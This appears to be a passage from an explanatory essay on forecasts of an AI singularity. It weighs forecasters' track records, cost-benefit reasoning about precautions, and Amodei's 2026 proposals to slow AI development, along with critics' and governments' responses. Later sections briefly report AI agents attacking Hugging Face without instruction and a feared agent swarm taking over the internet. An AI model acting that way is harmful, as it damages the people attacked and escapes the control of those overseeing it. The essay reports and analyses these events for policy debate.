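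Repeatedly predicting human-level AI in "twenty years" can be honest, though it looks bad because twenty years is close enough to interest people and far enough away to spare the forecaster embarrassment. If human-level AI has the same 3.4 percent chance of arriving every year, the even-chance date is always twenty years off, however long people have already waited. In the same way, a gambler waiting to roll a six is no closer to one after ten failures. With that yearly chance, the probability that human-level AI would not arrive between 1950 and 2012 was about 12 percent. Sixty years of failure therefore count against the people who kept saying twenty years, but they are weaker evidence than the long list of failed dates suggests.

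Recent forecasts have broken the pattern, since the date in the AI Impacts surveys moved almost two decades earlier between 2016 and 2024. Forecasters were responding to real developments in AI, though the shift could be an overreaction to impressive chatbots.

A more personal criticism is that forecasters place the singularity just within their own lifetimes because they hope it will save them. The writer Kevin Kelly named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after the journalist Joel Garreau and the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who had noticed it in her colleagues' predictions about uploading their minds. The best-known forecasts roughly fit the pattern. Good would have been 84 at the end of the period he forecast, Vinge would have been 86 at the end of his, and Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, his predicted year, if he lives that long.

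The larger data set does not support the law. Armstrong and Sotala compared each forecaster's date with their remaining life expectancy and found no tendency for the dates to fall just before the forecaster's expected death. If the law held, younger researchers would also give later dates than older ones, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found no relation between researchers' seniority and their forecasts. A forecast 15 to 25 years ahead falls within most adults' lifetimes, whatever they hope for. Some people may base their dates on when they expect to die, but this doesn't explain the forecasts as a whole.

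### Forecasts that were too cautious

Over the past decade, forecasts of AI capabilities have more often been too late than too early. In 2016, AI researchers expected machines to write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT was doing so in 2022. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. They expected the best AI to solve about 13 percent of the problems by June 2022, but it solved 50 percent.

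The Forecasting Research Institute has a better test, because its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the same questions to superforecasters and specialists. By 2025, enough of the short-term questions had resolved to be scored. Four were about AI. Three of these covered benchmarks, including MATH, and the fourth was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave the medal a 2.3 percent chance and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. On average across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcome a probability of about 10 percent, and specialists about 25 percent.

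Both groups were too cautious, and the group with the better general record was the more cautious. The four errors shared a cause. Language models improved faster at mathematics and reading than almost anyone outside the field expected, and a forecaster who missed that would have gotten all four questions wrong. Across all subjects, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. Participants tended to expect too much progress in climate technology.

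Unlike forecasts of how AI would do on tests, predictions about how it would change people's work have often been too early, including some by people who understood the technology very well. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the few people who had correctly foreseen the success of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists and train more of them.

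The tournament's record therefore gives reason to expect AI capabilities sooner than the cautious panels do, but much less reason to expect faster economic growth than they forecast.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

Daniel Kokotajlo had an unusually good record before AI 2027. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described popular chatbots, enormous spending on training and AI systems that reason step by step. Some of it came true sooner than he expected. He predicted that AI would play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in 2022. This success is a reason to take his later work seriously, though readers know about it partly because it succeeded, while other scenarios from 2021 attracted no attention once they had failed.

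AI 2027's early predictions were less accurate. The scenario forecast that in mid-2025 AI agents would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best models scored about 75 percent that August. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded all the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most predictions about events and behaviour were on schedule.

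At that pace, the 23 months between the scenario's publication and its superhuman coder would become about 35, moving the coder from March 2027 to the spring of 2028. The group published this mediocre result against its own interest. Kurzweil's 86 percent shows how generously forecasters can grade themselves when they want to have been right.

The group also changed its forecast dates, moving them about two years later during 2025 and then earlier again during 2026. The milestones differ slightly between updates, so the dates aren't strictly comparable.

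Forecasters who learn from evidence should move their dates in both directions, so these swings don't prove that the dates are meaningless. The group's reasons were mostly specific. It moved its dates later after slow progress on measurable quantities in 2025, then earlier after faster growth in the length of coding tasks and METR's report on Anthropic. A date that slipped by a year every year, with no reason given, would be more suspect.

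The swings show how little the evidence narrows down the date. Someone who relied on the 65 percent grade in February would have expected a delay, but nine months later the graders themselves expected none. The next large measurement could easily change their forecast again, and the uncertainty around any of their dates is larger than the shift from one update to the next.

### How far to follow insiders or outsiders

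The institute found no significant relationship between how accurate the tournament's participants were on short-term questions and how worried they were about long-term existential risk, so the tournament gives no reason to trust one side over the other based on its record. The population forecast suggests why short-term success can mislead. The doomsday curve would have been near the top of a ranking of forecasters by their results in 1985.

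Insiders know more, but they chose their field partly because of what they already believed. Their average forecast therefore reflects both what they have learned and those earlier beliefs, and an outsider can't separate the two. When the same insiders change their forecast, selection explains much less of the change because the group is made up of the same people, so the size of the change is a better guide for an outsider than the forecast itself.

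Suppose a reader gives a superhuman AI researcher a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2028, and a group of insiders has just raised its estimate from 30 percent to 50 after seeing new measurements. The insiders' odds have risen from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of about 2.3. If the reader trusts their reading of the evidence, she should multiply her own odds of 1:9 by the same factor, which gives about 21 percent. If she suspects that they interpret every result too eagerly, she might count the evidence at half strength by using the square root of the factor, which gives about 15 percent. Either way, she has no reason to adopt their 50 percent unless she also finds their reasons for the original 30 percent convincing.

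She should make this adjustment only once for each piece of evidence, such as METR's November report, however many forecasters react to it. She should also adjust when insiders push their forecasts later, as they did in 2025. If she read only the alarming updates, she would drift towards an early date regardless of the facts.

Narayanan and Kapoor have become less sure that AI self-improvement is far off. Their change of mind deserves more weight than a similar shift by people already inclined to expect a singularity, because they had good reason to keep dismissing the subject if the evidence had allowed it.

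Outsiders have their own bias. Superforecasters rely heavily on how often similar things have happened before, so they did badly on the resolved questions where AI did something unprecedented. Readers therefore have good reason to move some way from the cautious panels towards the specialists, who were also wrong but less so, on what AI will be able to do in the next few years. Insiders' knowledge of models doesn't give them the same advantage in predicting how fast hospitals, builders and governments will change. On those questions, Hinton's mistaken forecast about radiologists is a reason to stay closer to the economists, at least until some of the long-range growth forecasts have resolved.

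## How much the possibility should count in decisions made now

Two people may agree about what to do now even if one gives a superhuman AI researcher a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2028 and the other gives it 50 percent. Most people who buy fire insurance don't expect a fire. They compare the price of the policy with what a fire would cost them, and the same comparison works for a singularity.

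### When a precaution is worth its cost

Let p be the chance of a harmful event, L the loss it would cause, f the share of that loss that a precaution would avert, and C the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worth taking when

p × f × L > C

If p is 10 percent, f is 1 percent and L is 1,000, the left side equals 1, so the precaution is worth taking if it costs less than 1. If the units are billions of dollars, a government should be willing to pay up to $1 billion for a measure that will probably never be needed and would avert only 1 percent of the loss if it were.

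| What changes | p | f | L | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| Event much less likely | 1% | 1% | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Event much more likely | 50% | 1% | 1,000 | 5 |
| Precaution nearly useless | 10% | 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Precaution backfires | 10% | −1% | 1,000 | nothing |
| Loss includes future generations | 10% | 1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

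Halving any of the three numbers halves the answer, so the least certain one matters most, and that is seldom p. Raising p from 1 percent to 50 percent multiplies the answer by fifty, while reasonable guesses about f can differ a thousandfold, and people may even disagree about whether f is positive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, founded the company partly to show its competitors how to build AI carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that setting this example works better when the company is ahead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If the acceleration does more harm than the example does good, f is negative. Estimates of L vary even more, depending on whether they count only people alive today or everyone who might ever live.

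In the formula, p is the probability of a harmful event, and a singularity need not be harmful. Someone who thinks a singularity has a 20 percent chance of happening, and a 25 percent chance of ending badly if it does, should set p at 5 percent. A precaution that passes the test may still be a poor choice if the same money would do more good elsewhere.

### The case for giving it great weight

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made the best-known argument for prioritising this possibility in his 2021 blog series *The Most Important Century*. He argued that AI able to automate science and technology could quickly lead to a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy and lasts for billions of years, and that people alive when it began could influence everything that followed. He gave such AI a more than 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036 and about a two-thirds chance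 by 2100.

Many readers find it suspicious that they happen to live at such a moment. Karnofsky replied that the present is strange on any view. If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for another 8,200 years, the galaxy would have to hold several economies the size of today's for every atom in it, so growth at the current rate must be a brief episode in history. This answers the suspicion well, but it doesn't show that anyone can steer what comes next. Karnofsky ended the series by calling for vigilance rather than action, because he thought most people could not yet do much that would help.

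In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of technological progress within a decade or less, while parliaments and courts still work at human speed. Besides losing control of AI, they expect problems such as new weapons of mass destruction, small groups that use AI to seize power, a scramble for resources in space, and AI systems that might deserve moral consideration.

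MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some of these problems can't be left to future superintelligent advisers, because some decisions will come before such advisers exist and some opportunities close early. For example, countries may find it easier to agree on how to share resources in space while none of them knows who will get there first. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the work that should start now includes preventing any faction from secretly controlling advanced AI, drafting rules for space and for digital minds, and building AI tools that help officials reason well.

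Their argument about timing matters most because it answers the suggestion to wait and see. Suppose the starting precaution in the table costs 0.5, and a government will learn within a year whether the danger is real. Acting now brings an expected gain of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the government waits and can still avert 1 percent of the loss, it gains 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 in the one case in ten where it has to act. That averages 0.95, so it should wait. If waiting cuts what it can avert to a tenth of that, the average falls to 0.05, so it should act now. Chan and colleagues argue that an explosion would be like the second case. "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close", they write, in a passage that Stan quotes.

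In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) calculates that large spending to reduce the risk is justified even without counting future generations. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person. If the danger comes within the next two decades, spreading that sum over the period amounts to about 5 percent of output a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of output when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

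In this simple version, the money removes the whole risk. If it removed a tenth of the risk, only about half a percent of output would be worth spending. Jones therefore built another model in which the effect of spending is uncertain. Under most of the assumptions he tried, it is worth spending at least 1 percent of output a year. One percent is about two fifths of what the five largest data centre investors are expected to spend in 2026. But nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars removes, so his results show how much a good precaution would be worth, not whether anyone has found enough good precautions to spend that much on.

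### The case against

The formula can justify almost anything if L is large enough. Suppose the future could contain 10²⁰ people, and a precaution would avert 1 percent of a catastrophe that has one chance in ten billion of happening. The expected benefit is 100 million lives, more than the number of people who die worldwide in a year. A priority can therefore outrank all others if its supporters assume a large enough future, even when the evidence for it is weak. Philosophers call the willingness to act on such calculations fanaticism. Some avoid it by ignoring very small probabilities or by capping how much value can count.

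This is a good objection to relying on astronomical values of L, but a weaker one to taking AI risk seriously. The median respondent to the latest AI Impacts survey gave extinction or a similar disaster a 10 percent chance, and Jones's argument depends only on the people now alive. The objection does apply to an individual whose donation has perhaps one chance in a billion of making the difference, but her donation is also small, and a vote is equally unlikely to decide an election.

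Thorstad disputes the size of L itself. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he supposes that each century is worth v and that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r

If the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century, humanity can expect four more centuries. Removing 1 percent of this century's risk, which lowers it from 20 to 19.8 percent, adds a hundredth of a century, because the people it saves would still face a 20 percent risk in every later century. In general, removing a share of this century's risk adds the same share of one century's value, however high the risk per century is. A higher risk in every century shortens the future we can expect, which lowers the value of protecting it.

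People who give the long-term future priority usually reply that the danger is temporary. If the risk fell to 0.1 percent per century after this one, surviving this century would be worth a thousand centuries, and the same precaution would add two centuries, 200 times as much as before. One common reason for expecting such a fall is that a friendly superintelligence would protect humanity, so anyone who doubts the singularity should also doubt that reason. Thorstad's scepticism therefore lowers both p and L. It affects Jones's calculation much less, since the benefit there is the survival of people already living.

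Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, and they worry about measures that help in one future and do damage in another. Restricting advanced AI to a few licensed companies might prevent a disaster if AI is about to become superintelligent. If AI is a normal technology, the same policy would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few systems. If the policy brings a benefit of 10 in the first case and a harm of 2 in the second, it is worth adopting only when the first case has a probability above one in six. The decision here does depend on the disputed probability, and survey estimates fall on both sides of one in six.

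They recommend resilience instead: stronger defences against cyberattacks, better reporting of AI incidents, more technical expertise in government, and a variety of AI systems so that one failure doesn't spread. Governments would lose little by taking these measures if nothing dramatic happened. However, resilience depends on society having time to recover between shocks. A hospital can restore its files after an attack, but not if the attacker improves faster than the hospital can repair its systems. A government that declines to estimate the probability and relies on resilience alone is still making a judgement, because it is acting as if the case for stronger measures is weak.

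Others complain that people who expect a singularity neglect existing problems. Hughes accused libertarian singularitarians of dismissing inequality and global warming because they believed the singularity would solve them. He compared them to religious believers who see no point in redistributing wealth or cutting carbon emissions when the Kingdom of Heaven is near. He allowed, however, that people who expect all problems to vanish suddenly may be a minority of the movement.

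This is right as a criticism of certainty. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance that AI will solve climate change should still value cutting emissions about 90 percent as much as she otherwise would, and half as much if she puts the chance at 50 percent, so only near-certainty justifies inaction. Money and attention are limited, however, and a government that spent Jones's 1 percent of output on AI risk would have to take it from something else. Hughes also points out that circuit breakers that could cut off dangerous AI from the internet might give repressive governments more control over the internet.

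### Saving for retirement at age 30

Expecting a singularity does little by itself to settle even an ordinary personal decision. In a hypothetical example, a 30-year-old is deciding whether to save more money for when she is 65. She cares equally about the present and the future, and a dollar matters half as much to her when she is spending twice as much.

| Future | What a saved dollar becomes | Her yearly spending at 65, compared with now | Value of a saved dollar, compared with a dollar spent today |
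|---|---|---|---|
| No singularity | $2 | 2 times | 1 |
| Abundance for everyone | $20 | 100 times | 0.2 |
| High returns to capital, but no paid work | $10 | the same | 10 |
| Catastrophe | nothing | nothing | 0 |

If there is no singularity, she is already saving the right amount, because another dollar would do her as much good now as later. In a future of abundance, saving is nearly pointless because she will be rich anyway. In the third future, AI takes her job before she has saved much and everyone lives on what they own, so she badly needs every dollar she put aside.

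Suppose a saved dollar is worth 1 to a saver if there is no singularity, 0.2 if a singularity brings abundance, 10 if it brings high returns to capital but no wages, and 0 if it brings catastrophe. If she gives a singularity a 30 percent chance, split equally among its three outcomes, a saved dollar is worth 0.7 + 0.02 + 1 + 0 = 1.72 on average, and she should save more. If she instead gives abundance 18 percent, high returns 2 percent and catastrophe 10 percent, the average is 0.94, and she should save slightly less, although the total chance of a singularity is still 30 percent. With catastrophe held at 10 percent, the advice changes when the chance of high returns without wages is about 2.7 percent. No survey of AI timelines measures that chance.

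Chow and colleagues argue that expecting riches or death should discourage saving. They consider abundance and catastrophe, but not this future. The result also depends on what the saver owns. If the high returns go to a few AI companies, money in a savings account won't earn them.

None of this would justify giving up saving altogether. The values in the table apply to small changes in how much she saves. There is still a 70 percent chance of no singularity, and in that case, if she had saved nothing, she would be poor in old age and each extra dollar would matter much more to her.

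The same reasoning applies to education. A four-year degree that pays off over forty years loses most of its financial value if AI takes over the work after five, whereas a six-month course loses little. That favours shorter training and skills useful in several jobs, but only moderately, because such forecasts can be wrong. A student who took Hinton's 2016 advice and avoided radiology gave up a career that still exists. One person who chooses to work on AI risk is likely to have a tiny effect on the outcome, but may also give up very little if they would enjoy the work as much as their alternative.

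### Policies that make sense on every view

In 2009, Treder argued that although nobody can say when or if a spectacular new technology will arrive, people should take part now in the decisions that will shape it, because governments and companies are already making them. The probability of a singularity hardly matters when judging a policy that would save more than it costs even without one, since any protection against a singularity is an additional benefit.

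Much of the British government's recent programme would be useful even if AI never improved again. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI able to build itself without human control would be a "dangerous tipping point". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A bill would also make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. Britain had just suffered an attack on its Department for Work and Pensions that appeared to involve AI tools. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the country recorded more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, which is enough to justify better defences.

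Measures that everyone can support may be too weak for the scenario that worries people most. For example, faster reporting of cyberattacks would do little to stop a company from automating its own research.

### Commitments that take effect at a threshold

People who disagree about how likely the singularity is may still agree on what should happen if AI reaches a certain level. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes one such rule, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires extra safeguards as models reach specified thresholds of capability and risk. A sceptic can accept this kind of rule at a low expected cost. If she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a threshold will ever be reached, a safeguard that would cost $100 has an expected cost of $5.

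The threshold has to come early enough to leave time to respond. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every five months or less. Suppose a safeguard takes ten months to build. Work must begin when AI reaches 42 percent of the dangerous level if the doubling time is eight months, but at 25 percent if it is five. A threshold that seemed early enough when a company wrote it can therefore become too late if AI starts to improve faster.

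Someone must also decide when AI has crossed the threshold. Anthropic and Cotra already disagree about whether the company has crossed its own threshold for accelerated research. A company that would lose revenue by admitting this has an obvious reason to be slow to reach that conclusion. Outside auditors would help, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game.

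### Amodei's call to slow down

Deliberately slowing AI development is a greater burden than setting a threshold, because it falls on everyone whether or not the danger is real. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) nevertheless called for companies to improve AI more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

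His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in a different order:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
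3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei says he saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that he wants companies to use the time for alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), testing, careful operations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

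The delay would also postpone benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, a generous assumption made for illustration, each year of delay would mean 20 million more deaths. With 8.3 billion people alive, a one-year delay would save as many lives as it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about a quarter of a percentage point. If Amodei is right about what the time would achieve, the case for slowing is strong even on these figures. But if rivals kept going and a less careful company took the lead, the chance of extinction could rise, and both that added risk and the postponed benefits would be reasons not to slow down.

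Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's second essay, in November, proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. For the speed limit, he suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait, which could grow over time. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

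A waiting period matters little at first and more as progress accelerates. If a new generation takes four months to develop, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 12 percent. If a generation takes only two weeks, the same wait doubles the cycle. The rule therefore sets the minimum time per generation that keeps growth finite in Ord's analysis. A 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, but a 14-day wait allows up to 26, enough for enormous progress. Older models could also continue the research during the wait.

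### Objections and responses from governments

Some critics think the plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, argued that nobody knows how to reliably tell whether a model will be dangerous, so companies could carry on as before with official approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

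Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He cites the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first, the benefits of the technology, and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that the first reason applies only to a pause that China doesn't join, and asks whether Amodei would want one that included everybody. If he would not, his disagreement with the bill's supporters is about how dangerous AI is, so a treaty with China would not resolve it.

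Other critics distrust the person making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that racing for market share is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI likes the November essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. The only federal bill Anthropic had backed was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Anthropic could answer him by supporting a strong bill. Its motives don't affect whether a speed limit would work, but they are a good reason to have someone else set and enforce it.

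The leaders of competing companies were mostly favourable. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Mowshowitz thinks evaluators have so far had less access than employees, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

Governments responded very differently. The newsletter writer Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. When AI executives visited the White House on 29 September, the Speaker of the House promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White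 House* (2026). Still, that month's voluntary White House accord encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluators, and the United States and China set up a hotline for AI incidents.

Britain has used stronger language. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency next year. It would require that people can notice and stop AI that goes wrong, developers disclose risks, independent experts can check their work, and AI stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it. So far these are aims with no enforcement mechanism, and they don't include a limit on speed.

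In the United States, Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act bill to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may respond coolly. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, and Democrats will hold about 60 percent of the House and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, so a law that Trump opposes would need many Republican votes.

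On 3 December, Donald Trump signed a law that speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. His administration says it will allow companies to build more data centres, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. The law requires new data centres to pay for any extra electricity demand or supply their own power, but it won't slow the development of the AI that runs in them.
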